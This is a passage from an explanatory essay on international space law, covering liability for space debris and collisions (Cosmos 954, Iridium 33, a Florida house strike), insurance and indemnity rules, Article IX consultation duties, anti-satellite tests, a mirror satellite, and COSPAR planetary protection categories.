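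If one satellite damages another in space, the launching State pays only if the damage was its fault or the fault of people for whom it is responsible. The law professor Sundahl, quoted by Michigan Public (2024), contrasted this rule with the one for debris that "lands on an innocent person". The difference is reasonable because people on the ground take no part in spaceflight and cannot avoid falling debris, whereas satellite operators have chosen to accept the risks of orbit.

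A collision in space may also harm a third country. If wreckage from two satellites falls on a farm there, the farmer's government can claim the full amount from either launching State without proving fault. The two launching States then split the compensation according to how far each was to blame, or equally if that can't be established. If the wreckage hits a third country's satellite instead, that country must show that at least one launching State was at fault.

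Compensation must restore the victim to the condition that would have existed without the damage, and the Convention sets no upper limit. A country that hosts commercial launches therefore accepts unlimited liability for damage the rockets or satellites cause.

The Convention does not cover a launching State's own nationals. It also excludes foreigners while they are helping to operate the space object, or while they are near a launch or recovery site at the launching State's invitation. These people have to rely on domestic law or contracts.

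### From claim to award

Only a state can claim under the Convention, so an injured person or company needs a government that is willing to act. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The victim's state of nationality may claim. If it does not, the state where the damage happened may do so, and after that the state where the victim permanently lives.
2. The claimant has one year from the damage, or from identifying the launching State, to present the claim. It can revise the amount later if the full extent of the damage is not yet known.
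3. The two governments negotiate through diplomatic channels. The victim need not try the launching State's courts first, but a government cannot claim for damage that is already the subject of a case there.
4. If they have not settled within a year of the claimant's notice that it has submitted its documents, either side can demand a Claims Commission. Each appoints one member, and together they choose a chairman. If they cannot agree on one, either may ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint the chairman.
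5. The commission decides whether compensation is due and how much, normally within a year, and publishes its decision. The decision binds the two states only if they have agreed that it will. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must "consider in good faith".

A launching State cannot block a commission by refusing to take part, because the chairman can then decide the case alone. It can still decline to pay what the commission recommends. The claimant would have a public, reasoned award from a neutral chairman, which would be embarrassing to ignore, but no means of collecting the money.

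No government has tested this. *From orbit to courtroom*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes the crash of the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 as the Convention's only precedent, and the parties settled that case without setting up a commission.

### Cosmos 954

The Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954 on 18 September 1977 with a nuclear reactor on board. Within weeks the satellite was behaving abnormally. On 24 January 1978 it entered the atmosphere off Canada's west coast and broke up, scattering radioactive debris over the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan.

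In its statement of claim, reprinted with the *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), Canada complained that the Soviet Union had given no warning. On the day of the crash, the Soviet ambassador told Canadian officials that the reactor was designed to be destroyed on re-entry and that any pollution would be insignificant. All but two of the fragments that searchers later recovered were radioactive, some lethally.

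The Canadian armed forces and the country's Atomic Energy Control Board searched until mid-October, with a break for the spring thaw. The United States contributed equipment and experts. The Soviet Union offered to send specialists, but Canada declined and asked for technical information about the reactor, which arrived slowly and was incomplete.

| Phase of the search | Total cost (C$) | Amount claimed (C$) |
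|---|---|---|
| 24 January to 20 April 1978 | 12,048,239 | 4,414,349 |
| 21 April to 15 October 1978 | 1,921,905 | 1,626,826 |
| Whole operation | 13,970,144 | 6,041,175 |

Canada's claim was modest. Schwartz and Berlin (1982) explain in *After the Fall* that Canada claimed only incremental costs, leaving out what it would have spent on the same personnel and equipment anyway. It did not ask for interest or include the American contribution, which cost an estimated $3 million. The statement of claim is dated 23 January 1979, one day before the anniversary of the crash.

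Canada's main legal argument was that the Soviet Union was absolutely liable under the Convention. Showing "damage" was difficult because the claim listed only the cost of finding and removing the debris, and no injuries or wrecked buildings. Canada argued that radioactive debris had damaged property by making part of its territory unfit for use, and that the cost of the search was part of the loss because Canada had a duty to limit the harm. Canada also relied on Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty.

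In the statement, Canada also made two arguments from general international law. First, it argued that absolute liability had become a general principle for very hazardous activities, especially those involving nuclear energy. Second, it argued that the satellite had violated Canada's sovereignty simply by entering its airspace and leaving debris on its territory. Schwartz and Berlin consider the claim for mere trespass extremely weak. They found no earlier decision on falling satellites and argue that the Convention would have ruled out such a claim even if general law had allowed it.

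The argument about property is much better. If clean-up costs did not count, a government that left radioactive metal on the ground until someone fell ill would have a stronger claim than one that removed it promptly.

The two governments met three times in 1980 and signed a protocol in Moscow on 2 April 1981. The Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million "in full and final settlement of all matters connected with the disintegration" of the satellite. The protocol does not mention the Convention, admit liability or explain how the parties arrived at the sum.

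Canada recovered about half of what it had claimed and just over a fifth of what the search had cost. The discount may reflect doubts about the legal argument, or the risk that the Soviet Union could decline to pay a commission's award. It may also have been an ordinary diplomatic compromise. Later governments can cite the case as an example of a state paying for a clean-up, but not as a ruling that it had to.

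### Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251

On 10 February 2009 two satellites collided almost 800 kilometres above Siberia. Iridium 33 was a working communications satellite belonging to an American company. Cosmos 2251 was a Russian military satellite that had been out of control since about 1995.

Trackers had catalogued 1,715 pieces of Cosmos 2251 and 657 pieces of Iridium 33 by June 2023, according to NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2023). More than 1,200 of these were still in orbit. The Cosmos fragments made up about a fifth of all catalogued objects at altitudes between 640 and 760 kilometres.

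Neither government claimed compensation. The first obstacle was deciding who the launching States were, which complicates most commercial missions. The Convention's rule on collisions applies when an object of one launching State damages an object of another. Russia had also launched Iridium 33, on a Russian rocket from Baikonur in Kazakhstan, because the company had bought the launch there. The United States had not registered the satellite.

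von der Dunk (2010), in *Too-Close Encounters of the Third Party Kind*, concludes that the Convention probably did not apply, because Russia was a launching State of both satellites. Even if the company's purchase made the United States a launching State as well, one launching State of Iridium 33 would have been claiming against another, and the Convention has no rule for that. Von der Dunk finds it ironic that Russia could not recover its losses, because the Convention defines launching States without mentioning companies, as the Soviet Union had wanted.

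The next obstacle would have been proving fault, which the Convention does not define. Von der Dunk starts from a legal dictionary, which defines fault as an error of judgment or a failure to meet some standard of conduct. This assumes that the person at fault could have acted differently. Nobody could steer Cosmos 2251, but Iridium 33's operator could have moved it if warned. The owner of the working satellite would then be at fault, which seems the wrong way round.

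The result changes if fault also depends on what each side knew. If Russian officials had known that a collision was likely and kept quiet, Russia would have been largely to blame, but they denied knowing. The United States had the best tracking network in the world, and its public data predicted that the satellites would pass 584 metres apart. The margin of error was several kilometres, so the forecast could not distinguish a collision from a safe pass. An operator that moved its satellite after every forecast that imprecise would waste a lot of fuel.

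After a collision at sea, a court can ask which ship broke the navigation rules, but there were hardly any such rules for satellites in orbit. The Space Review's *Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 three years later* reports that Russia denied any duty to dispose of a dead satellite, and that Iridium denied any duty to move its satellite even if it had known a collision was coming. The article supports Russia's position on the law. Without a rule on disposal, warnings or right of way, each side would have had to persuade a commission that the other had fallen below a standard that no treaty set out.

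The governments also had little to gain from a claim, since Cosmos 2251 was worthless and Iridium had a spare satellite in orbit. They had a good deal to lose, because the wreckage could hit other countries' satellites for decades, and liability for that damage would depend on who was at fault for the original collision, whichever satellite the fragment came from. A government that brought the question of fault before a commission in 2009 risked a public finding that later victims could use against it.

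Using AI to steer satellites may make fault even harder to prove. Li (2025), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, warns that a state might avoid liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own, so the state itself breached no standard of care. Li proposes writing standards of care for such systems. Arguing that the AI acted on its own would not help a state whose satellite caused damage on the ground, because liability for that damage is absolute and does not depend on fault.

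### A house in Florida and a warehouse in Poland

In March 2021 mission controllers in Houston released a 2.6-tonne pallet of used batteries from the International Space Station. NASA expected the pallet to burn up, but on 8 March 2024 a 1.6-pound metal support from it went through the roof and upper floor of the Otero family's house in Naples, Florida, while the family's son was in the next room.

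If the house had been in Mexico or Canada, the Convention would have applied and nobody would have needed to prove negligence. The Oteros could not use it because it excludes a launching State's own nationals, as the space lawyer Christopher Johnson explained to the magazine Supercluster. Their claim fell under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the US government for negligence but not under strict liability.

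Worthy (2025), the family's lawyer, describes the case in *A Defense Attorney's Guide to the Galaxy*. She first argued that Americans deserved the same protection as foreigners, so NASA should pay without proof of fault. Alternatively, she argued that NASA had been negligent, because its own inspector general had criticized its debris models six weeks before the release and an accident of this kind does not normally happen without carelessness.

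The family asked for about $84,000 for losses that their insurance did not cover, including distress and lost business. In November 2024 they accepted NASA's settlement offer. NASA paid $44,151.22, which the family shared with their home insurer. The settlement did not resolve whether NASA had been negligent or whether Americans should have to prove negligence.

The Convention did apply to an accident in Poland the following year. SpaceX launched a Falcon 9 rocket from California on 1 February 2025. Smithsonian Magazine's *SpaceX Rocket Stage Burns Up Over Europe and Crashes in Poland* reports that a propellant leak kept the rocket's upper stage from leaving orbit as planned. On 19 February pieces fell near Poznań, and what seemed to be a fuel tank landed beside a warehouse. Universe Today's *When Space Junk Comes Home* reports damage to electrical equipment and a concrete block.

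The United States was a launching State because the rocket flew from American territory, and a launching State's liability for damage on the ground is absolute. But the owner of the damaged property could not present a claim under the Convention, and the Polish government did not rush to present one. Polskie Radio reported that a Polish minister had told lawyers in his department to find the people affected but had said it was too early to decide whether the United States should pay. Poland had until February 2026 to present a claim. In November 2025 Worthy still gave Cosmos 954 as the only example of a claim under the Convention.

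Poland's caution is understandable because a formal claim would have required its diplomats to seek payment from an ally for a small repair bill, which the owner could recover more easily from an insurer or from SpaceX.

### Insurance, recourse and indemnities

The Convention determines which state pays the victim's government but leaves open whether the money ultimately comes from taxpayers, a company or an insurer. National laws differ widely on this.

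American law protects launch companies from very large claims. A company that wants a launch or re-entry licence must buy insurance, or show that it has enough money, to cover the "maximum probable loss" to third parties. The government cannot require more than $500 million of cover. It indemnifies the company for claims above the required amount, up to a limit of $1.5 billion in 1989 prices. The limit rises with inflation, and Worthy cites an official estimate that it was $3.1 billion in 2017 dollars. The company is responsible for any claims beyond the limit.

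Suppose a licensed rocket did $5 billion of damage to third parties and the company had the maximum required insurance. At 2017 prices, the insurer would pay the first $500 million, the government the next $3.1 billion and the company the remaining $1.4 billion, if it could. If the damage was abroad, the United States would owe the foreign government the full $5 billion under the Convention, even if the company could not pay its share.

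These rules apply to launches and re-entries. Von der Dunk pointed out in 2010 that American law required no such insurance from a company that only operated a satellite or bought a launch, and that radio licences did not require it either. If a collision happened several years into a mission, the government could therefore have to pay for the damage without any insurance to cover it.

Britain takes the opposite approach and requires operators, under the Outer Space Act 1986, to indemnify the government against claims. The act originally set no limit on this liability, which made British licences unattractive to companies, and in 2015 Parliament provided for one. The government set it at €60 million for ordinary missions, so taxpayers pay anything above that.

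Estonia may be stricter. *Satellite Damage Beyond Insurance* (Teige, 2026) reports that the Estonian cabinet backed a space bill on 26 November 2026. The bill would normally require operators to have €60 million of insurance per incident. The state could also recover an international compensation payment in full from the operator, even if the operator was not at fault.

Full recourse gives a company the strongest reason to be careful, but only up to the value of its assets. A start-up with a few satellites cannot repay a billion euros, so the state carries the risk beyond the company's insurance anyway. A cap on recourse makes the taxpayer's share explicit and lets the company find affordable insurance, but it also removes the company's financial reason to prevent damage above the cap.

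Missions that involve two countries also need an agreement between the governments. On 4 December 2026 the UK Space Agency published a summary of an arrangement with New Zealand for joint missions to service satellites or remove debris. According to EconoTimes' *UK Publishes Summary of UK-New Zealand Satellite-Servicing Liability Framework* (2026), the arrangement assigns responsibility across five stages of a mission, but it is not binding and leaves insurance to separate agreements for each mission.

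### Whether liability deters accidents

There has been one formal claim in more than fifty years. The number of claims alone doesn't show whether this is because liability has made states careful, because accidents are rare, because victims find other ways to get paid, or because claims are too difficult to bring.

There is good evidence that claims are rare largely because damage is rare. Schwartz and Berlin cite a newspaper report that debris had fallen on foreign territory at least 45 times before the American space station Skylab came down in July 1979, and that the only casualty was a Cuban cow. Students marched on the American embassy in Havana with live cattle to demand compensation, but the report mentions no official claim. Before Skylab fell, NASA's general counsel promised that the United States would pay for any damage. The station scattered tons of debris over Australia, but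 nobody reported any damage.

Some victims may also be unable to identify a launching State. A 500-kilogram ring fell on a Kenyan village in December 2024, and Kenya's space agency could say only that it was presumably part of a rocket.

The prospect of paying compensation is probably a weak deterrent. A voluntary international standard now requires the expected number of casualties from a re-entry to be below one in 10,000. Suppose that a spacecraft is at that limit and that compensation for a death would be $10 million. The expected bill is then $1,000 per re-entry. The fuel and engineering needed to steer a large spacecraft into an empty stretch of ocean cost far more, so an operator that considered only compensation would let it fall uncontrolled.

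The pallet that hit the Oteros' house is consistent with this. NASA let it come down uncontrolled, although the United States would have been absolutely liable if it had hit a house in almost any other country. But NASA believed that the pallet would burn up, so the episode may show a poor forecast rather than indifference to liability. A 2023 report by the Federal Aviation Administration is stronger evidence. It found that uncontrolled re-entries from large satellite constellations might pose a higher risk than is desirable, and recommended encouraging operators to steer their satellites down, which half a century of absolute liability had not been enough to make them do.

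Liability may still have effects that a list of claims would not show. Insurers examine a rocket before they cover it, and governments set licence conditions partly because they may have to pay for damage. These effects could grow as space traffic increases. In *The risk of space debris falling to Earth and causing deaths* (David, 2026), experts say that the chance of a casualty is still low compared with everyday risks but has increased with the number of launches.

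There is less reason to expect the convention to deter collisions in orbit, because no government has ever had to pay for one. The most useful change after the 2009 satellite collision was that the American military began sharing orbital data with Russia and other operators. This arrangement had nothing to do with compensation and was already in preparation when the satellites collided.

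## The duty to consult before a potentially harmful experiment

Liability matters only once something has gone wrong, but Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires a government to consult other governments before it, or one of its nationals, does something in space that could harm their activities there. The rule dates from the early 1960s, when two American military experiments alarmed scientists and other governments.

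### Project West Ford

In the late 1950s, messages between continents travelled through undersea cables or by radio signals that bounced off the ionosphere, a layer of charged particles high in the atmosphere. The US military worried that the Soviet Union might cut the cables, and the ionosphere was unreliable. In 1958 the MIT Lincoln Laboratory began planning an artificial substitute for the ionosphere, a ring of 480 million copper needles around the Earth at an altitude of about 3,600 kilometres. Each needle was 1.78 centimetres long, half the wavelength of the signals it would reflect, and thinner than a human hair.

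Astronomers feared that the ring would spoil optical and radio observations. Britain's Royal Astronomical Society protested, and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* ran the headline "U.S.A. Dirties Space". The space lawyer Listner recounts in *The Paradox of Article IX and National Security Space Activities* that an American committee found the astronomers' concerns unsubstantiated. The Kennedy administration nevertheless promised in August 1961 not to conduct a second launch until scientists had evaluated the first.

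The first launch, on 21 October 1961, failed because many of the needles stayed in clumps. Later ground tests suggested that they had touched and welded together, as clean metal can in a vacuum. In May 1962 the Committee on Space Research, an international scientific body, set up a group to examine potentially harmful experiments, and the group demanded that the United States consult it before trying again. The Soviet Union was also pressing the United States at the United Nations. The United States agreed to share its results, consult before similar experiments and give advance warning of launches.

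The second launch, on 9 May 1963, worked, and the laboratory used the ring to send radio transmissions. Eight weeks later there was no sign of harm to astronomy. The pressure of sunlight pushed most of the needles out of orbit within a few years, but 44 clumps more than 10 centimetres across remained in April 2023. The military dropped the idea, partly because communications satellites had made it unnecessary.

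### Starfish Prime

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, near Johnston Island. The Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion, forming an artificial radiation belt, parts of which lasted for years. The radiation ruined at least six satellites over the following months, including Ariel 1, Britain's first. AT&T's Telstar 1, which NASA launched the day after the explosion, failed within eight months, partly because of the radiation.

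American scientists badly underestimated the strength and duration of the radiation belt that Starfish Prime created, and other countries suffered some of the damage. The West Ford planners' forecast was roughly right, and outside critics of that experiment were too pessimistic.

### From agreement to consultation

The Soviet draft declaration of June 1962 would have required "prior discussion and agreement" with other countries before any measure that might hinder their peaceful use of space. The Soviet delegation submitted it a month before the Starfish Prime explosion, so the explosion cannot have prompted it. The West Ford needles are a more likely reason, and Listner also traces the rule to them. Starfish Prime later strengthened the argument for such a rule by disabling another country's satellite.

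The Soviet wording would have given every affected country a veto. Paragraph 6 of the 1963 Declaration still required discussion, but not agreement. A state with reason to believe that its own or its nationals' experiment would cause "potentially harmful interference" had to consult before going ahead, and other states could request consultation. This was much easier to accept for the United States, which was running secret satellite programmes that the Soviet Union wanted to ban.

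The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had already banned nuclear explosions in space in the Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed in August 1963. Consultation was therefore a rule for experiments that governments were not willing to ban.

Article IX repeats paragraph 6 almost word for word and adds a sentence on contamination. It contains four rules:

- *Due regard.* States must conduct all their space activities "with due regard to the corresponding interests" of the other parties.
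- *Contamination.* They must avoid harmful contamination of space and celestial bodies, and damage to the Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter. In practice this mostly concerns microbes.
- *Duty to consult.* A state must consult before an activity if it has reason to believe that the activity would cause potentially harmful interference with other parties' peaceful activities in space.
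- *Right to request consultation.* A state that has reason to believe another's planned activity would cause such interference may ask to discuss it.

### Due regard

The treaty does not define due regard. Listner treats it as a duty of care and asks what a reasonably prudent state would do when carrying out the same kind of activity. The answer changes as operators gain experience. Listner adds that rival powers are unlikely to agree on what is reasonable.

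*Sunlight on Demand?* (Helled and Mettler, 2026), by University of Zurich researchers, includes a legal assessment by the lawyer R. Messerli. Messerli reports that commentators interpret "due regard" as a form of due diligence. A state should not set out to impede other states' space activities, and it should take appropriate care to prevent harmful interference with them. How much care is appropriate depends on the scale and severity of the possible harm and how easily the state could foresee it.

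Some writers draw much more specific duties from these words. Byers and Boley (2023), in *Who Owns Outer Space?*, argue that due regard already obliges a state to carry out an environmental impact assessment before it licenses a very large satellite constellation. Schrogl (2026), an editor of a standard commentary on the treaty, argues that jamming satellites, testing anti-satellite weapons and crowding orbits with large constellations are incompatible with due regard because they prevent others from using space peacefully.

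Schrogl's argument is strongest for jamming, whose only purpose is to stop someone else's satellite from working. A large constellation provides a service, and the harm is a side effect, so the question is how much care its operator took. An impact assessment would be a sensible way to show that care, but it is harder to argue that the treaty requires one, because the procedure its drafters chose for risky activities was consultation.

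The space-law blog Ground Based Space Matters carries the opposite argument, that the treaty requires states only to consult about harmful interference, not to avoid it. This is correct about the sentence on consultation. But the treaty also requires due regard for other states' interests, and a government that consulted, learned that its experiment would destroy another state's satellite and went ahead unchanged could hardly claim to have shown it.

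### Who decides whether to consult

The state that plans the activity decides whether it has to consult. No international body reviews the decision, and other states cannot take it to court without its consent. The duty applies if the state "has reason to believe" that there would be interference, whether or not it believes this. A government that has a report predicting damage meets this test even if its officials choose not to read the report.

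Listner considers the threshold unworkably low. In Listner's reading, the word "potentially" means that a state must consult if it can imagine any scenario in which its activity would interfere with someone else's. Since no launch is free of risk, nearly every launch would require consultation. Listner calls this a "hair trigger" and suggests it may be one reason governments do not use the rule.

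The text allows another reading. The duty arises when an activity "would cause potentially harmful interference". The word "would" suggests that the state must expect some interference, and "potentially" suggests that it need not be certain the interference will be harmful. An ordinary satellite launch, from which nobody expects any interference, would not trigger the duty. Starfish Prime would have triggered it even on the planners' optimistic forecast, because they expected some artificial radiation and could not be sure that satellites would withstand it.

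The duty expressly covers activities that a state's "nationals" plan, so a government must consult about its companies' plans whether or not their conduct counts as its own. The duty applies only to interference with other parties' exploration and use of space, so a project that kept people awake or disoriented birds would not trigger it on that ground alone. Messerli notes, however, that scholars count ground-based astronomy as exploration of outer space.

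### What consultation involves

Article IX requires "appropriate international consultations" but does not describe them. It sets no deadline, provides no form to fill in and does not list the facts a government must disclose. Governments consult one another directly because the Soviet Union refused to give the UN Secretary-General a role.

General international law partly clarifies what the duty to consult requires. In 1957 an arbitral tribunal considered a French plan to divert water from Lake Lanoux, which feeds a river that flows into Spain. It held that France had to consult Spain in good faith and take Spain's interests into account, but did not need Spain's consent. If the same standard applies in space, a government has to give others enough information to judge the risk while it can still change the plan, so announcing a launch the night before would not be enough.

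A study reproduced by the Space Studies Institute describes consultation as a firm duty, but notes that the treaty gives an objecting state no veto. If a state refused to consult, others could turn to the dispute procedures of the UN Charter, which include negotiation, mediation and arbitration. Most of these also require the refusing state's consent.

The right to request consultation concerns activities "planned by another State Party" and, unlike the duty to consult, does not mention nationals. If, as Cheng argues, a private mission counts as the state's own, the right covers companies too. On the narrower readings, a government could reply that it has not planned anything. That would be a poor excuse, because the duty to consult already covers its nationals' plans.

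The other difference makes the right broader, because a state can request consultation over a threat to peaceful space activities in general, even if none of its own satellites is at risk. A country with no space programme could therefore request consultation about a launch that endangered others' satellites.

### Anti-satellite tests

Listner found in late 2022 that no state had ever formally invoked either the duty to consult or the right to request consultation. Tests of anti-satellite weapons were the most obvious occasions to do so, since they scatter debris through orbits that other countries use.

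On 11 January 2007 China destroyed one of its old weather satellites with a missile, creating more than 3,000 fragments large enough to track. China said that it had alerted the United States, Japan and others beforehand. Listner notes that even if it had, it did not present the warning as consultation under Article IX. Japan asked China to confirm the test after it had taken place. Some people have described this as a request for consultation, but the right to request consultation applies only to activities that are still being planned.

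Western intelligence agencies probably knew that a test was coming, so their governments could have requested consultation in time. A request would have revealed to China how much they knew.

In February 2008, the United States shot down a failing spy satellite, USA-193. It had announced the operation well in advance, but no government asked for consultation, so secrecy does not explain the lack of requests. India's 2019 anti-satellite test also took place without any formal step under Article IX.

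On 15 November 2021 Russia destroyed Cosmos 1408, a dead Soviet intelligence satellite, in a test that produced more than 1,500 trackable fragments. The crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, took shelter in their spacecraft. Russia at first denied destroying the satellite and admitted it a day later. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general who had headed a Defence Ministry research institute, told a Russian news agency that Russia had broken no agreement and was "not obliged to warn anyone" about such tests.

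The test very likely met the threshold for consultation, because Russian planners knew the satellite's orbit and could calculate that debris would cross the paths of other countries' spacecraft.

Governments responded to the Russian test mainly by trying to stop such tests. In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of this kind, and that December the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same promise. *Space Security* argues for a treaty banning them. As they did with nuclear explosions in 1963, governments prefer to ban an experiment rather than consult about it when they consider it dangerous enough.

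### China's complaint about Starlink

In December 2021, China complained to the UN Secretary-General that Starlink satellites had come close to its space station twice that year and endangered the astronauts on board. It relied on Article V, which requires states to report phenomena in space that could endanger astronauts' lives or health, and did not ask for consultation under Article IX. It also reminded the treaty's members that Article VI makes states responsible for what their private companies do in space.

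The United States replied in January 2022 that neither approach had been close enough to meet its criteria for an emergency warning. It added that it would have contacted China directly if there had been a significant probability of a collision.

Listner sees the complaint as a way around Article IX. On this account, China borrowed the idea of harmful interference to embarrass the United States, but avoided a formal request that other states could later cite as a precedent against China. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that the two approaches had already happened, and Article V suits a report about past dangers better than Article IX does. China could still have requested consultation about future Starlink manoeuvres near its station, but it did not.

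The exchange served some of the purposes of consultation. The United States had to explain publicly how it decides whether to warn another country about a close approach, and it accepted that it would warn China in a serious case. It did this on behalf of a private company that owned the satellites. But the explanation came months after the events.

### Reflect Orbital's mirror

On 9 July 2026 the FCC approved Eärendil-1, the first mirror satellite from the Californian company Reflect Orbital. It will carry a reflector 18 metres square at an altitude of about 625 kilometres. Helled and Mettler calculate that it will light up a patch of ground at least 5 kilometres across, about as brightly as a full moon. The company hopes to have more than 50,000 satellites with much larger mirrors by 2035.

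Astronomers objected to the mirror, as they had objected to West Ford. The American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to refuse the licence, and astronomical societies in Argentina and Spain filed objections. The International Astronomical Union wanted the company to keep the beam at least 160 kilometres from listed observatories and to publish a schedule of where the mirror would point. More than 1,800 individuals also wrote in.

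In its *Order and Authorization* (2026), the FCC decided it could regulate the satellite's radio and debris plans but not the mirror. It refused to impose the astronomers' conditions, which it considered redundant because the company had promised to coordinate with NASA, the National Science Foundation and astronomers. The licence requires the company to keep those promises. The FCC added that a single test satellite was unlikely to do the harm critics predicted, and declined to consider the planned constellation because nobody had applied to launch one.

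Messerli points out that the FCC's limited powers do not reduce the United States' obligations to other countries. If the United States has reason to believe that the mirror would cause potentially harmful interference with foreign astronomy, it must consult before the satellite flies.

Whether the single satellite triggers the duty to consult is arguable. It will operate for about a year, and the company says it will keep the beam away from professional observatories. But the Royal Astronomical Society told the FCC that even one mirror would do significant harm. On the less demanding reading of the threshold, such objections from professional astronomers in several countries are probably enough to require at least a conversation.

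There is much less doubt that the constellation could cause harm. Messerli cites modelling in which light from thousands of bright mirrors scatters in the atmosphere and causes significant losses for some telescopes, even if no beam points at an observatory. Once the company applies for a licence, the United States will have that study and the objections on file.

The societies in Argentina and Spain could raise objections with an American regulator, but only their governments can use Article IX. Messerli's assessment, published in August 2026, does not mention any government asking to consult. *Private companies could ruin the night sky for the entire world* (Pultarova, 2026) reports the view that international space law has no tools to stop such projects. That is accurate in that no foreign government could block the launch. One could still ask for the pointing schedule and the brightness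 measurements that astronomers failed to get through the FCC, and the United States would have to justify a refusal.

### Whether the duty is empty

The duty can be called empty because governments have never used it, despite more than fifty years of opportunities. Critics expected this, and the Space Studies Institute's study quotes one who thought such clauses have very limited effect and leave states ample room for "arbitrary decisions".

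Listner attributes the lack of consultations mainly to military secrecy. A government that consults about a weapons test reveals what it is testing, while one that requests consultation reveals what its spies have found and sets a precedent that rivals can use to pry into its own programmes. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore both had reasons not to begin consultations.

Listner suggests that decades of silence may have created a rule of customary law that exempts national security activities from consultation. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a customary rule requires states to act as they do in the belief that the law permits or requires it, and silence is little evidence of what they believe. The clearest statement Listner cites comes from Dvorkin, who had retired and may not have been speaking for Russia. Listner concedes that the exemption is "notional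 for the time being". Article IX has no exception for military activities, and states' failure to use it does not repeal it.

However, governments often do informally what Article IX requires, without citing the article. The United States announced the 2008 intercept in advance. China claimed to have given warnings before its 2007 test, which suggests it thought failing to warn would look bad. In 2022, the United States told China that it would give notice of a likely collision.

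It is difficult to credit Article IX with any of this. Countries warn one another about collisions because they want to protect their own satellites. *Space Security* cites the political scientist James Clay Moltz, who found that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on weapons in space in return for safe access to it. They would have wanted that access even without a duty to consult. Better evidence of the article's influence would be an experiment that a government changed or abandoned because another had invoked Article IX, but there is no known example. The closest is West Ford, but the United States agreed to consult on that experiment before the treaty existed.

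Failing to consult has had some consequences. China met strong criticism in 2007 and has not destroyed another satellite since. But Russia had seen that reaction and carried out its own test anyway, so criticism evidently will not deter a major power that wants a test badly enough.

Failing to consult could matter more in a claim for compensation. After a collision in orbit, the victim's government has to prove fault, and Article IX is one of the few agreed standards it could cite. If a fragment of Cosmos 1408 destroyed a working satellite, the owner's government could argue that Russia was at fault partly because it had reason to expect such damage and consulted nobody. No government has made this argument, and a government that did would still have to prove where the fragment came from.

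Governments have also stayed silent about commercial satellites, and military secrecy does not explain that silence. Listner notes that Starlink has caused astronomers the same kind of concern as West Ford did, yet no state has requested consultation with the United States about it. Governments with satellite companies of their own may not want to invite similar requests. Countries with large telescopes but no planned constellations have less to lose by asking. Reflect Orbital's first mirror is now due to launch in 2027 (David, 2026, *Reflect Orbital wants to launch thousands of sunlight-beaming mirrors to space*), so any of these countries could still request consultation before the launch.

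## Planetary protection against biological contamination

Governments have never formally invoked the duty to consult in Article IX, but space agencies apply the article's sentence on contamination whenever they send a spacecraft to another world. The treaty does not define the key phrases in that sentence ("harmful contamination", "adverse changes in the environment of the Earth" and "appropriate measures") or create a body to interpret them.

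Planetary protection means measures to avoid carrying Earth life to other worlds or bringing extraterrestrial life to Earth. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), the scientific body that demanded a say in the West Ford experiment, passed resolutions on the subject in 1964, three years before the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature.

### How a scientific committee writes the rules

COSPAR (2026) quotes Articles VI and IX in its current planetary protection policy and describes the policy as a "voluntary and non-legally binding standard". A government therefore does not breach the treaty merely by departing from the policy. But a government accused of harmful contamination would struggle to show that it had taken appropriate measures if it had ignored the standard that other spacefaring states use.

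COSPAR interprets "harmful" contamination narrowly, as contamination that would spoil research into the origin of life and its chemistry or threaten life on Earth. Its policy does not protect the Moon or planets for their own sake, so a company could level a lunar plain without departing from it. COSPAR also excludes heritage sites and space debris.

A panel of scientists and agency representatives, with members from the United States, China, Russia, India and Japan among others, reviews published research and proposes changes to COSPAR's planetary protection policy. COSPAR's Bureau then approves the changes. Engineers have to follow the policy only once a space agency adopts it. Stoll (2026), in *2025 ESF MSR study*, explains that the European Space Agency (ESA) requires its missions to comply with COSPAR's guidelines, that a European technical standard turns the guidelines into numbered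 requirements, and that each project adapts those requirements to its own spacecraft. NASA has its own directives and technical standard.

To apply COSPAR's planetary protection policy to private companies, a government has to make compliance a condition of their licences. COSPAR recommends that operators give the licensing authority a reasoned argument that they will meet the policy's objectives. In the United States, the FAA's payload review is the government's main opportunity to ask for this argument, because NASA's rules cover only missions that NASA runs or takes part in.

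### The five categories

COSPAR sorts missions by destination and by what the spacecraft will do there. Landers face stricter requirements than orbiters, and the strictest apply to missions that bring material back from places where life might exist.

| Category | Typical missions | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter's moon Io, some asteroids | Documentation, and a trajectory that keeps rocket stages away from protected worlds |
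| II | The Moon, Venus, comets, Jupiter itself | The same, plus reports of where hardware came down and, for lunar landers, a list of certain organic materials |
| III | Orbiters and flybys of Mars and icy worlds | Clean-room assembly, an inventory of organic materials, and evidence that contamination is unlikely |
| IV | Landers on Mars and icy worlds | The same, plus counts of microbes on the spacecraft, limits on contamination and, for some missions, sterilized parts |
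| V, unrestricted | Samples from the Moon or Venus | Nothing beyond the rules for the outward journey |
| V, restricted | Samples from Mars | Containment or sterilization of everything that touched Mars, and safety tests before samples leave containment |

Icy worlds are nearly round bodies with an outer layer made mostly of water ice, such as Jupiter's moon Europa. The 2026 edition puts missions to all of them in Category III or IV by default. To move down to Category II, an operator must show that there is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of any part of the spacecraft reaching an environment warmer than −28°C within 1,000 years. No known Earth organism can multiply below that temperature. The operator has to show that the mission is safe, which is the reverse of the "presumption of approval" in the American Space Commerce Certification.

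### The 1 in 10,000 limit for Mars

In the 1960s COSPAR required each mission to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing another world to Earth life that could survive and spread there. This history comes from a directive by NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, reproduced in *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman* (Cowing, 2026). Isaacman says the number simply reflected what dry-heat sterilization could achieve at the time, which would mean it was not an estimate of how much contamination the search for life could tolerate.

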